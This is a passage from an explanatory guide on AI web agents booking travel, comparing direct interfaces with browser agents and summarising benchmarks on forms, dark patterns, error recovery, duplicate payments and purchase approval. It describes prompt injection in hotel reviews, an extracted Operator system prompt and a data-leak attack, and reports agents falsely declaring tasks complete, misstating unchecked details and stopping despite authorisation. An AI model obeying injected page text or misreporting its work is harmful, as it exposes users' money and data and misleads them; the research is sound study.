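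A typed action may also depend on the same web pages as a browser agent. If a site has no suitable direct interface, developers can write a fixed script that operates the page and present it to the agent as a single action. In Jiang and colleagues' Google Maps example, the script enters two locations, chooses driving directions, and reads the travel time from specific parts of the page. A redesign could break the script, but a developer can test and fix it once, whereas a browser agent has to work out the clicks again on every run.

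A script of this kind doesn't get around a seller's ban either. United's definition covers any software that acts for a passenger to book its flights, whether it clicks on a page or calls a named action, and the ban applies unless United has authorised the software.

### The WindTunnel results

nekuda's *WindTunnel benchmark run* (2026) reports August results comparing direct interfaces and browser agents on the same tasks. The company sells payment tools for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in how agents make purchases. Its test used WebMCP, which lets a website give an agent tools to call directly. Agents with these tools succeeded in 97 percent of attempts, while the five browser methods, which used screenshots, page structure or both, succeeded in 84 to 94 percent.

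The summary gives a total of 2,352 runs, but the 10 methods, 49 tasks and three attempts per task it describes would make only 1,470. The detailed results show that six methods attempted each task six times and the other four attempted it three times, which makes 2,352. The individual results add up to 1,004 successes in 1,029 attempts with direct tools (97.6 percent) and 1,173 in 1,323 with browser methods (88.7 percent).

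The overall success rate is a poor guide to bookings because nekuda classed only four of the 49 tasks as transactions. The benchmark had no travel site, and 21 of the tasks involved only finding information, which took one or two steps. The table gives the number of successful attempts at each transaction.

| Transaction | Direct tools | Browser methods |
|---|---|---|
| Book a haircut | 20 of 21 | 22 of 27 |
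| Book a consultation and cancel it | 21 of 21 | 23 of 27 |
| Register two people for an event | 21 of 21 | 27 of 27 |
| Buy a T-shirt as a guest | 0 of 21 | 14 of 27 |
| All four | 62 of 84 (74%) | 86 of 108 (80%) |

Direct tools did better on the appointments, but all five direct methods failed every time on the only full store checkout. These methods used several different models, so the shop's tools probably didn't support some part of the checkout. Jiang and colleagues describe the same limitation in public interfaces. Browser methods could attempt the whole checkout, and two of them bought the T-shirt every time. Another, which used Claude with screenshots, failed all six times.

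The checks also missed details that a customer would care about. For the haircut, the agent had to book the earliest appointment with a particular stylist, but the published check covers only the service and the customer's email address. For the consultation, the check only counts the customers in the database, so an agent that made the appointment and never cancelled it could pass. Because of these gaps, which affect both kinds of method, even 21 successes out of 21 don't show that every detail was correct.

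The difference in speed and cost is clearer. For the haircut, the median time was 9 to 15 seconds with direct tools and 44 to 174 seconds with browser methods. Each attempt cost about 1 to 3 cents with direct tools, depending on the model, and 7 to 39 cents with browser methods. Most of the saving comes from not rereading the page at every step, so it should be larger for longer bookings if the interface covers the whole booking.

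### Choosing a route

The best route depends first on what the seller permits, and then on how much of the booking its interface supports.

| Route | Better choice when | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Browser agent on the seller's site | The seller allows agents, and some necessary step exists only on its web pages | It is slow, and the site may still block it |
| Travel company's app in a chatbot | The user wants help finding an offer but is happy to complete the purchase | The chatbot may ignore the app, and the choice is limited to one company's offers |
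| Direct interface | The seller has authorised the agent, and the interface covers payment and cancellation | A missing operation can make the whole booking impossible |
| Booking personally | The seller forbids agents, or the agent can't get past a check | The user has to do the work |

A booking can combine these routes. The San Diego couple could use a hotel company's app to find a refundable room, let an agent compare flights on sites that allow it, and buy the tickets themselves if the best fare was on United. If they booked the hotel through a direct interface, they should first check that it could also cancel the room. Otherwise they might have to cancel on the website, close to the deadline.

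## Searching, filling in forms and refusing extras on an unfamiliar site

Agents can often complete a travel form, as Wang and colleagues showed with a mock flight booking. Mistakes that leave the form looking complete are often the more serious ones, because nothing prompts the agent to stop and check.

### Errors in travel forms

| Page element | What the agent can get wrong | What a reviewer would see |
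|---|---|---|
| Airport autocomplete | It types "San Diego" but doesn't select the airport from the list | An error message, or another airport's code above the results |
| Date picker | It corrects one date and changes the other by accident | The wrong number of nights |
| Filters | It filters for free cancellation, then changes the dates, which clears the filter | Non-refundable rooms among the results |
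| Near-identical fares | It takes the cheapest of several fares for the right flight | The right flight and time, but a fare without a carry-on bag |
| Passenger details | It swaps the travellers' birth dates or invents a missing phone number | A complete form with no errors |
| Pop-ups | It accepts an offer to clear the screen | A trial membership or newsletter that nobody requested |
| Pre-selected extras | It continues without unticking a box | An extra charge on the bill |

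When a visitor types in the airport box, a flight site usually suggests matching airports. It uses the one the visitor selects and may ignore the typed text. An agent that types "San Diego" and moves on to the dates without selecting a suggestion can leave the destination blank or set to a city from an earlier search. The code SAN above the results is better evidence that the site has the right destination than the text in the box.

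Many date pickers use one calendar for both dates, so the first click sets the departure and the second sets the return. If the agent clicks 4 May by mistake and then clicks 3 May to correct it, some sites restart the selection and others treat the new click as the return date. Typing the dates avoids the calendar, but an agent that types 03/05/2027 for 3 May will enter 5 March on a US site.

An agent can fail to apply a filter without getting an error message. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chung, Byun and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to filter a list of software projects by the programming language TypeScript. It clicked the word "TypeScript" in one project's entry instead of the filter option, so the list didn't change. The agent then sorted the list, picked the top project and declared success. An agent could make the same mistake on a hotel site by clicking the words "free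 cancellation" beside one hotel.

Mistakes in passenger details are the hardest to spot, because a site's checks won't catch two valid birth dates entered for the wrong people. Before paying, the couple need to compare the names and dates in the booking with their own documents.

### Choosing between near-identical offers

Airlines often sell the same flight at several fares with different terms. Suppose the cheapest fare to San Diego is $430 without a carry-on bag, and the next is $460 with one. Two tickets cost $860 without bags or $920 with them, so neither option meets the couple's conditions. An agent that picks the cheaper fare still appears to have met the $900 limit.

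Chung and colleagues built *WebStep*, a set of 1,800 tasks on ten replica sites, to find out where runs like this go wrong. After every action, the software redraws the page from a simplified record of the site's state. The record includes the agent's position on the site, including its search terms and filters, and which facts about each item have appeared on its screen. The researchers can therefore check whether an agent that booked a room ever opened the page with the cancellation policy.

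One of the sites offers accommodation, and a typical task there is to book the cheapest cabin in Chicago with a pool for three guests from 15 to 19 April. The shortest solution takes seven actions: searching for Chicago, filtering for cabins, filtering for pools, sorting by price, opening the listing, entering the dates and guests, and confirming.

Every task has exactly one correct answer. Many also have decoys, which look the same as the correct item in the search results but differ in a detail shown only on their own pages. The table gives results for the 180 accommodation tasks. Overall success is the share of tasks in which the agent found the right listing, multiplied by the share of those it finished correctly.

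| Model | Found the right listing | Finished the task after finding it | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 91.7% | 96.4% | 88.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 93.5% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 70.0% | 77.0% | 53.9% |
| Fara-7B | 52.2% | 59.6% | 31.1% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 47.8% | 24.4% | 11.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 51.1% | 17.4% | 8.9% |

An agent can pass without pressing the last button if it has reached the right item and gathered enough information to act, so these success rates can overstate how often agents finish the task. This matters little for Sonnet 4.6, which took the final action in 97 percent of the accommodation tasks. Fara took it in only 6 percent, and its developers trained it to stop before entering personal and payment information.

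Sonnet 4.6 did much worse on ClawBench's travel tasks, probably in part because WebStep leaves out CAPTCHAs, changing content and account creation.

More decoys made even the best agents less reliable. Across all ten sites, Sonnet 4.6 found the right item in 98.7 percent of tasks with one decoy and 89.8 percent of tasks with three. GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 93.6 to 83.5 percent, and Qwen's from 78.2 to 51.4 percent. A real flight search can easily show more than three similar fares.

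The researchers located the first mistake in a failed run by comparing it with a successful run of the same task and finding the last state that both had reached. When the two runs then took different routes, the failed run had most often opened the wrong item's page, which accounted for 33 to 79 percent of these cases, depending on the agent. Other runs failed because the agent committed too early, usually without opening enough items or looking at other pages. Some agents instead kept going after they could have finished. When GPT-5.4 did this, 64 percent of its extra actions opened more items.

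In one case of early commitment, UI-TARS had to buy a dress with a two-year warranty. It added a plausible dress to the cart without scrolling down to the specifications, then stated that the dress had the warranty. The couple should worry most about a similar mistake, in which an agent claims that a hotel rate is refundable without checking the cancellation terms. Only the full record would show that it never looked at them.

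### The same shop with clearer pages

Some errors depend on how the site presents its information. *Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents* (Elnaffar and Rashidi, July 2026) compared two versions of an online shop with the same products, prices and stock. The ordinary version kept its product data inside the page's program code. The clearer version also supplied the data in a structured form, labelled its buttons and fields more fully, and added dates and supporting evidence to its claims.

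The researchers tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 Fast in the Browser Use harness. Each model attempted each of five tasks ten times on both versions, for 300 runs in total. Two people graded the results. The table gives the number of full passes in 30 runs.

| Task | Ordinary version | Clearer version |
|---|---|---|
| Check stock and use the cart | 22 (73%) | 29 (97%) |
| Extract product details | 7 (23%) | 30 (100%) |
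| Compare products | 5 (17%) | 28 (93%) |
| Choose a product that meets several conditions | 18 (60%) | 23 (77%) |
| Find a store policy | 22 (73%) | 24 (80%) |
| All tasks | 74 of 150 (49%) | 134 of 150 (89%) |

Most of the improvement was in extracting and comparing information. On the ordinary version, agents often found the right product but returned incomplete details, and graders marked 43 runs as partly successful, compared with 3 on the clearer version. The average number of steps also fell from 9.3 to 6.5.

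Agents improved much less at the task most like a booking, choosing a product that meets several conditions, and the improvement could have been due to chance. They still overlooked conditions and chose the wrong products even when the information was easy to read. For the San Diego trip, a well-labelled site might help the agent find the cancellation terms, but the agent could still choose a room that doesn't meet one of the traveller's conditions.

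These results come from only five tasks in one small shop, and all three models are well behind those on sale in December 2026. Newer models may cope better with the ordinary version, which would leave less room for improvement.

### Design that steers buyers

Some pages deliberately use dark patterns, which are designs that steer people into choices they didn't intend, such as a large "Accept" button with the way to refuse hidden in a submenu. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduces TrickyArena, a set of four test sites on which researchers can switch 14 dark patterns on and off. One of the sites, a shop, can add a warranty to the cart without telling the buyer.

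The researchers ran six agents with GPT-4o on 88 combinations of a task and a single dark pattern, three times each. On average, the agents fell for the dark pattern 41 percent of the time. Skyvern and Browser Use, two of the best at completing tasks, fell for it 72 and 69 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for Agent-E, which was much worse at completing tasks.

The weaker agents mostly avoided dark patterns by failing at the task rather than by being more careful. The researchers watched recordings of 50 runs in which these agents had failed the task but avoided the dark pattern. In most of them, the agent had either got stuck on a pop-up or failed before the dark pattern could take effect.

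Several dark patterns together could be more effective than each one alone. Browser Use ignored a request for a political donation when it was the only dark pattern on a news page. After the researchers added three pop-ups, the agent clicked "donate now" while using parts of the page behind the pop-ups.

*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) compared agents with people on 700 tasks. In the 600 that the researchers generated, dark patterns worked on people 31 percent of the time and on agents 60 to 79 percent of the time. For OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, the gap was much smaller on the designs most relevant to a hotel bill, which add a cost without clear consent. Such designs worked on people 54.5 percent of the time, on o3 50 percent and on GPT-5 62.5 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 did much worse, at 86 percent, though it ran in a different harness.

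Results from live sites also suggest that people and agents have similar trouble with pre-selected options. In *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2025) inserted dark patterns into pages from 55 real websites, including Booking.com and Southwest, as they loaded in the browser. Both the 29 human participants and the five agents avoided pre-selected options less than half the time. They also did badly with trick wording and hidden information. Twenty-five of the participants believed the designs came from the websites themselves, so a customer who checks an agent's work may miss the same pre-selected option.

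The two studies got different results for false claims of popularity. Cuvin and colleagues found that such claims worked on GPT-5 almost 89 percent of the time, while the agents in *SusBench* avoided them more than 85 percent of the time. The tasks may explain the difference. In the example from *SusBench*, the agent only has to decline a free trial that it doesn't need. A popularity claim is harder to ignore when the agent has been told to find the "best" product or hotel.

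It is also unclear whether more capable models are more vulnerable to dark patterns. Cuvin and colleagues conclude that they are, because dark patterns worked 38.5 percent of the time on the smallest of four Qwen models and 73.7 percent on the largest. But the largest model also completed 38.6 percent of the tasks and the smallest only 11.7 percent, so the smallest may have avoided some dark patterns by failing before it reached them, as in TrickyArena.

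One example does support a direct effect of longer reasoning. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was allowed little reasoning, it dismissed a pop-up for an air fryer as marketing. When allowed more, it closed the pop-up but later treated it as a sign that the air fryer was worthwhile, and chose that product.

### A breakfast that nobody ordered

Suppose the agent finds a refundable San Diego room at $198 a night. Seven nights cost $1,386, and 13 percent tax brings the total to about $1,566, which is within the couple's $1,600 limit. But the site has pre-selected a $24 daily breakfast. If the agent clicks "Continue" without removing it, the total rises by $168 to about $1,734, or slightly more if breakfast is taxed too.

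A budget check would catch the breakfast in this case, but not if the room cost $175 a night. The room would then come to about $1,384 with tax, and the $168 breakfast the couple never requested would raise the total to about $1,552, still within their budget. Their detailed request ruled out insurance and paid seats but didn't mention breakfast, so "do not add any optional extras" would be safer.

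Shi, Fang and Chen (2026) tested a very similar situation in *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*. Their software, WebDecept, altered the pages of a test shop while agents carried out 45 shopping tasks. In one condition, it added an unrequested item, such as a donation, to the cart. In another, it raised the displayed total by 20 percent, so the total no longer matched the prices above it.

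Some agents received only a general warning that websites may not be trustworthy. Others had explicit rules to check that the cart contained only requested items and that the total added up, and to stop if the price looked wrong. The table shows how often agents went ahead anyway, as a share of the runs that reached the altered page.

| Model | Unrequested item, general warning | Unrequested item, explicit rules | Inflated total, explicit rules |
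|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 11% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 14% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 19% | 75% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 100% | 26% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 27% | 90% |

The explicit rules prevented most purchases of unrequested items, but the agent often bought nothing instead. With the rules, GPT-5.1's completion rate fell from 53 to 9 percent. That drop overstates the harm the rules did, because all the orders in the 53 percent included the unwanted item.

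In some runs, GPT-5.1 removed the item and completed the order correctly. A hotel customer would want the same, so the couple could tell the agent to remove any optional extra and to stop only if it can't.

The rules helped much less with the inflated total. GPT-5.1 never detected a 20 percent increase, either from screenshots alone or with the page's structure as well. It did better when the total was 50 or 100 percent too high. The breakfast raises the San Diego bill by only about 11 percent. A fixed limit is easier to check, since the agent can compare $1,734 with $1,600 without adding up the bill.

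GPT-5.1 almost never clicked pop-ups, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 clicked a generic discount offer in 62 percent of runs and an offer tailored to the user's request in every run. Even with explicit rules against trusting pop-ups, it clicked the tailored offers 89 percent of the time. A travel site could easily produce such offers from the destination and dates that the agent has just entered.

Even when Ersoy and colleagues told agents exactly how to avoid particular dark patterns, for example by removing the warranty before checkout, the agents fell for them 43 percent of the time. A separate model that inspects the page may work better. In tests by Cuvin and colleagues, such a model reduced the effect of dark patterns by an average of 28.6 percent, compared with 12 percent for warnings in the agent's instructions.

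A checker can also assess each click before the harness carries it out. In *Don't Click That*, Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a checker with a much larger penalty for approving a deceptive click than for blocking a legitimate one. On 50 booking tasks, it reduced the share of runs in which UI-TARS fell for a deception from 32 to 2 percent and raised the success rate from 36 to 58 percent. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because the paper gives a limit of three steps per task but reports averages of more than 16 steps without the checker. A checker that assesses only clicks could miss the breakfast, because the agent never has to click on it. To catch it, the checker would need to inspect the whole bill before approving a click on "Continue".

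### Text that gives the agent instructions

Prompt injection is text in a page or message that an agent mistakes for instructions. It is aimed at the agent, while dark patterns are mostly aimed at human buyers. A hotel review could contain a sentence telling agents to recommend that hotel or send the traveller's details to another site. Ersoy and colleagues noted in 2025 that few real-world attacks of this kind had been documented, whereas a review by consumer authorities, which they cite, found possible dark patterns on nearly 76 percent of the websites and apps examined. An unwanted extra is probably the more common problem in a hotel booking, but prompt injection could do more damage if the agent has access to a card, saved passwords or email.

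Telling the agent to be careful is weak protection because the model still has to recognise the problem. When Shi and colleagues changed a link to lead to another site, agents with explicit rules against leaving the original site still followed it in 84 to 100 percent of runs. The harness can enforce limits that don't depend on the model's judgement, such as restricting the agent to named sites, keeping it out of unrelated accounts, and withholding the card until the user approves the purchase.

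## Recovering from errors in the middle of a booking

An agent can do everything correctly and still find that a page won't load or a fare has changed. It can often recover in four steps:

1. Notice the fault.
2. Find out what state the booking is in, including anything the seller has already recorded.
3. Return to a safe point, the latest stage that the agent can confirm is correct.
4. Try another way, or stop and tell the user.

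The table applies these steps to four faults that could interrupt the San Diego booking.

| Fault | What the agent sees | What it has to find out | Safe point | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The session expires | A sign-in page or an empty form | Whether the site kept the chosen flights, fare and names | The last details that are still correct | Sign in again, or ask the couple to, and recheck every field |
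| The fare rises by $25 each | A total of $910 instead of $860 | Whether the fare itself rose or the site added an extra | The flight results | Find another flight under $900, or stop |
| The room sells out | An error, or only non-refundable rates | Whether it has already paid for the flights | The hotel results | Find another refundable room within budget, or stop |
| The payment page hangs | No confirmation and no error | Whether the seller received the order | None until the agent knows this | Look for a booking without pressing "Pay now" again |

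The sold-out room is a bigger problem if the agent has already bought the flights, because going back to the hotel results doesn't cancel the flights. A safer order is to find suitable flights, book the refundable room, and then pay for the flights. If the fare has risen by then, the couple can cancel the room for free.

### Whether agents notice faults

*WAREX* tests agents on websites that temporarily fail. Its software sits between the agent's browser and the site, and delays or replaces some of the site's responses. The researchers added three kinds of fault to existing benchmarks:

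- Network errors delayed a page by ten seconds and displayed an error page.
- Server errors returned code 500, which means that the site failed to handle the request.
- Page faults delayed scripts by ten seconds, so some buttons and images were missing or broken.

When a network or server error occurred, the agents often gave up, whereas a person would usually refresh the page. All the agents used GPT-4o in the main tests. On WebArena, the average run fell from 12.6 steps to about three when these errors occurred. The table shows success rates, including tests in which the researchers told the agents to refresh the page after an error.

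| Benchmark | No fault | Network error | Network error, told to refresh | Server error | Server error, told to refresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4% | 3.7% | 7.1% | 5.3% | 9.0% |
| REAL | 17.0% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 7.1% | 8.9% |
| WebVoyager | 42.0% | 2.0% | 41.0% | 30.0% | 41.0% |

The instruction apparently restored almost all of the lost success on WebVoyager, but the paper's figures conflict. For server errors on WebVoyager, the text gives a gain of only 0.25 percent, while the table gives 11 points. Page faults did little harm on WebVoyager's live sites, which load many scripts, but did more on the simpler test sites.

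Models newer than GPT-4o also have trouble with faults that people can work around. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* compares 519 tasks on normal websites with the same tasks after a recoverable change, such as a temporary error or outdated data. Six agents, including ones built on Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored an average of 22.9 percentage points lower after the change. On a smaller set of 140 tasks, people scored 10.0 points lower on their first attempt.

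In 75 percent of failures, the agent declared the task finished although a required change was missing. One type of fault made the site report success without saving anything, and agents failed 70 percent of those runs. The researchers chose faults to test recovery, so these figures don't show how often real bookings go wrong. They do suggest that an agent should reopen a form after saving it to check that the details are still there.

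Agents can also fail to notice that a click did nothing. *BrowserForge* (2026) examined 100 runs by a small model and found that in 29 of them the model clicked the same spot at least four times while the page stayed the same. A harness could detect this by counting identical clicks. Looking at the page more often would help too, since *OpenWebRL* (2026) reports that misplaced clicks and missed filters are more likely when an agent performs several actions between observations.

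Most failed clicks are easy to fix by trying again. *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made 35 percent of actions fail at random. People still completed every part of every task, but took an average of 10.3 steps instead of 7.0. Eight models completed 3 to 10 percentage points fewer of the tasks' checkpoints than without the failures.

### Why paying again can create a second booking

An agent can repeat a flight search without harm because a search only reads data. Retrying a payment is riskier because the seller may have already completed the order, even though the confirmation never reached the browser.

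Suppose the agent presses "Pay now" for the hotel, the page hangs, and the couple's account shows no reservation. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, describe three situations that can look identical at this point. Applied to the hotel, they have these results:

| What happened to the first request | Result if the agent pays again | Result if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| It failed and can't complete later | One booking | No booking |
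| The seller is still processing it | Two bookings | One booking |
| It succeeded, but the account page is out of date | Two bookings | One booking |

Paying again is safe if the seller confirms that the first attempt ended without a booking and can't complete later. It is also safe if the seller recognises the second request as a repeat. Some direct interfaces do this with an idempotency key, a code unique to each order that the software sends with every attempt. If the seller has already received that code, it returns the original result instead of creating another order.

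Without a key, the usual precaution is to check before retrying. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a procedure for this. After an unclear response, the software waits and then checks for the expected result. It stops if it finds the result, waits and checks again if it can't tell, and resends the request only if the check shows that the result is absent. The check has to cover every important detail, because a record may exist but be incomplete.

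*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested how well agents handle this problem in 25,930 runs on simulated services, including billing and email. When a request had succeeded but the reply was lost, the six stronger models duplicated it in 0.5 percent of runs, because they usually checked before retrying. When the original request was still being processed, they duplicated it in 56 percent of runs. That rate was 25 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 68 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. In 90 percent of all runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that the task was complete.

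Li also proves that checking can't solve the problem completely. If an agent always finishes the booking within time T when the first request is lost, it must send a second request by then. Now suppose the first request is only delayed and completes after more than T + λ, where λ is how long a new booking takes to appear in the account. The agent sees the same pages in both cases, so it still sends the second request, and the seller makes two bookings.

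If the seller guarantees that every request finishes within time Δ, the agent can wait for Δ + λ and then check. In tests where every delayed request took 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking prevented duplicates in 99 percent of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour left duplicates in 16 percent of runs. A traveller rarely knows the longest possible delay, so an empty account page after a short wait doesn't show that the booking failed.

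Keys worked much better. When every simulated service accepted a key, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28 to 4 percent, and none of the 432 delayed requests that the agents retried with the original key created a duplicate. But the agent has to reuse the same key, and in *RetryBench*, GPT-5.6 Luna did so in only 10 of 40 decisions when the prompt also contained an invalid "candidate recovery key".

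These experiments used direct requests, so the exact rates may differ for agents clicking through a website. A browser agent usually can't add a key to a checkout page or see whether the site already uses one. Before anyone pays again, the agent or the couple should:

- open the seller's list of bookings in a new tab, because reloading the payment page may resend the order;
- look for a confirmation email;
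- check the card account for a pending charge;
- ask the seller whether the first attempt has ended and can no longer create a booking.

If an agent finds a booking or charge after an error, it has reason not to pay again. If it finds neither, it still needs to check with the seller before paying again. The harness, the software that runs the agent, shouldn't resend payments automatically either. In Li's tests, automatic retries cut the share of runs that completed the task without a duplicate from 72 to 50 percent.

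### Giving stalled work to another agent

When an agent gets stuck while searching, another agent can try a different route. *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried, 2026) tested a system in which a manager model divides a task among up to four agents, each on its own virtual computer. The manager reviews their screenshots and messages as they work. It can cancel a stalled agent and start a replacement, either from the beginning or from the stalled agent's last page. It can also revise the plan up to ten times.

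In one task, the user wanted to know what identification Amtrak passengers need. Several attempts stalled on Amtrak's landing page or in search results, so the manager sent an agent directly to the passenger identification page, where it found the answer.

A London to Seoul trip needed more changes. The manager had agents look up flights and two hotels at the same time. When the Google Flights search ran into trouble, the manager sent another agent to Skyscanner. A search for "The Joseon Hotel Seoul" on Booking.com found nothing, so the manager suggested other spellings, such as "Josun Palace Seoul". Trying other spellings is sensible during research, but before booking, an agent would have to confirm that the similarly named hotel was the one the traveller meant.

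The main experiments used Claude Opus 4.6 as the manager and Qwen3.6-27B for the other agents. The table compares the system with a single Qwen agent.

| Benchmark | Success, one agent | Success, with a manager | Median minutes, one agent | Median minutes, with a manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 43.8% | 48.5% | 26.6 | 21.4 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 52.2% | 55.6% | 18.5 | 33.6 |
| WebTailBench | 20.8% | 29.5% | 39.0 | 55.2 |
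| Odysseys | 8.5% | 34.0% | 162.4 | 110.3 |

On WebTailBench's flight tasks, the success rate rose from 14 to 34 percent. The largest overall gain was on Odysseys, where agents can often research several parts of a trip at once. The system kept most of that gain without a stronger manager, reaching 32.0 percent when Qwen managed the other Qwen agents.

In a separate test of a smaller model on 36 OSWorld tasks, allowing the manager to revise its initial plan ten times during the run raised the success rate from 27.8 to 58.3 percent. But a stronger single agent may be a better choice than a team of weaker ones. Opus 4.6 alone completed 44.5 percent of Odysseys tasks within 100 steps, more than the team it managed.

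All the travel examples were read-only tasks, so none involved a payment. If two agents tried different ways to pay, both could buy the tickets. Restoring a virtual computer to an earlier state wouldn't cancel an order the seller had already received. Koh and colleagues don't consider their system ready for live accounts and recommend human approval for irreversible actions. For the San Diego trip, several agents could compare flights and hotels, but only one should be able to pay.

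### Saving a workflow with its checks

An agent that repeatedly performs the same kind of search can learn from earlier mistakes. *ReUseIt* (Liu, Sra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs a task and several variations of it five times each. The system uses the failed runs to write checks for important steps, and the successful runs to write fallback actions for when a check fails. The agent can retry a failed step up to three times before asking the user for help.

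On Booking.com, an agent tried to add adults by clicking the plus sign beside "children". On Google Flights, another selected a round trip when the user had asked for a one-way flight. Checking that the page shows the requested number of adults and trip type can catch such errors before the agent starts comparing prices.

Across fifteen groups of web tasks, the average success rate rose from 24.2 percent with only the user's request to 70.1 percent with the saved workflow. The rate was 50.1 percent when the workflow included the checks but not the saved fallback actions. Agents often repeated their first mistake when they had to work out a correction themselves.

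The improvement is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain because a GPT-4o judge graded the runs, and it agreed with a person on only 78 percent of the 45 verdicts the researchers checked.

The flight task, one of a separate group of six, was to search for a ticket with a particular route, date, cabin and number of passengers. The average success rate across the six tasks rose from 27.9 percent with the request alone to 86.5 percent with saved workflows. Each flight search took about 2 minutes 38 seconds. The system needed 20 runs to build the workflow, which would take about 53 minutes if done one after another.

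That could be worthwhile for someone who searches for similar flights every week, but not for a couple planning one holiday. The agent also can't learn to make purchases by buying 20 real tickets. A developer could use a replica site, or save only the steps before payment, but the agent still wouldn't learn how a particular seller's live payment page fails.

### Comparing the cost of recovery

The best way to recover depends on where the error occurs. Refreshing a search page takes almost no effort, while a payment problem may justify a long wait or a phone call.

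| Remedy | Time and money | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Refresh the page | A few more steps | The page may still fail; refreshing a payment page may resend the order |
| Check before paying again | At least one lookup, and possibly a long wait | The first payment may still complete after the check |
| Use an idempotency key | Almost no extra time, if the seller supports it | A changed or missing key can still allow a duplicate |
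| Add a manager and more agents | Manager fees averaged $0.38 per Online-Mind2Web task and $0.90 per Odysseys task, plus the cost of running the other agents | 44 percent of Online-Mind2Web tasks and 66 percent of Odysseys tasks still failed |
| Save a workflow | About 53 minutes of agent runs for the flight search, plus model costs | About 30 percent of runs in the fifteen-task test still failed |
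| Hand the task to the user | The user's time, and possibly a higher fare by the time they respond | The user may also misunderstand what the seller has recorded |

Extra checks don't necessarily help a strong model, because it may already be making them. When Li added software that checked before every retry, Opus 5.5's duplicate rate stayed at 23 percent, while a weaker Microsoft model's fell from 40 to 35 percent. An immediate check couldn't detect most of the remaining errors.

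### When to hand the task back

Stopping early has drawbacks, since a fare may rise while the agent waits for an answer, and Opus 4.6 completed many more Odysseys tasks when it had more steps. An agent that is still finding useful offers should usually continue. If it repeats an action and the page doesn't change, it should try another route or ask for help. Continued activity isn't evidence of progress, since failed runs on ClawBench often took more tool calls than successful ones.

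An agent can't get past some barriers by retrying. *AgentHeal* (2026) tests whether agents can recognise obstacles such as CAPTCHAs, login walls and removed pages, then find another source that meets the user's original goal. Switching sources works well for information that several sites provide. For a booking, changing sellers can also change the price and cancellation terms, so the agent should ask first unless the user has already allowed it.

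An agent has the strongest reason to stop when it can't tell whether a payment went through. Li found that the stronger models created duplicates less often when they couldn't check a request's result (13 percent) than when they could (28 to 31 percent). They usually asked a human operator for help if they couldn't check, but often trusted an out-of-date result if they could. The simulated operator always knew the actual result, whereas a traveller may have to contact the seller to find out.

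The agent also needs to explain the problem clearly. In an early study for *ReUseIt*, six participants spent about 15 minutes finding the mistakes in three failed runs, and another 15 minutes or so writing instructions to fix them. After a payment problem, a useful message would include the seller, the amount, when the agent pressed "Pay now", what the page showed, and where the agent has already looked for a booking. The OSWorld retry experiments showed that a specific reply from the user is worth the effort.

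The couple can include a rule for this in their original request:

An agent should submit each payment only once. If no confirmation appears, it should not submit the payment again, even if the user's account shows no booking. It should tell the user what happened and what it has checked.

An instruction like this reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Each task in Li's main tests included a sentence instructing the agent to perform every action exactly once. When he removed that sentence for six models, their duplicate rate for delayed requests rose from 58 to 71 percent. A harness that blocks a second payment until the user allows it would be safer.

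## Approval before payment

A harness that blocks a second payment until the user allows it can also block the first. Most booking mistakes cost nothing until the agent sends the final request, so a user who checks the booking just before then can still fix them for free. An approval step at that point fails if the agent buys something without permission, or if it stops when the user has already given permission.

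### Asking too little and asking too much

If a couple asks what a San Diego room costs and the agent books one, it has clearly acted without permission. The problem is less obvious if they approve a room at $1,566, the site adds breakfast, and the agent pays $1,734, because they did approve a purchase, but without breakfast and at a lower price.

The opposite failure occurred in the ClawBench runs that stopped on the last page even though the instructions had authorised the order. It can also occur earlier in a booking. OpenAI warns developers that GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask a question when the answer could materially change the result, so it may stop when the user expects it to make a reasonable assumption and carry on. A question about bed sizes asked overnight could delay the booking until morning.

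An unnecessary question usually does less harm than an unwanted non-refundable booking. But if an agent asks about everything, the user may stop reading the questions, so developers have to decide which actions need approval. Willison (2025), citing a copy that the security researcher Johann Rehberger extracted, reports that OpenAI's Operator had instructions to ask before the final step of any task with external effects. In an unofficial copy, *OpenAI Operator System Prompt*, this rule covers purchases and appointments, but the agent must not ask before adding items to a cart.

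Requiring approval before payment protects the user's money better than their data. Willison describes an attack in which Operator took a private email address from a signed-in account and leaked it through a text box. The approval rule wouldn't have prevented this, because the agent wasn't buying anything.

### Four controls on a purchase

| Control | Setting for the San Diego trip | What it can stop | What can still go wrong |
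|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every purchase | The couple review the hotel and the flights separately | Any mistake they notice | The screen omits a detail, or they overlook it |
| Spending limit | $1,600 for the hotel, $900 for the flights | The $1,734 room with breakfast | A non-refundable room for $1,480 |
| List of permitted sellers | Two hotel companies and the airlines that allow agents | A purchase from an unfamiliar travel agency | The wrong room from a permitted seller |
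| Payment entered by the user | The couple type the card number themselves | Any payment before they act, if the agent has no other card | Wrong dates or names already in the order |

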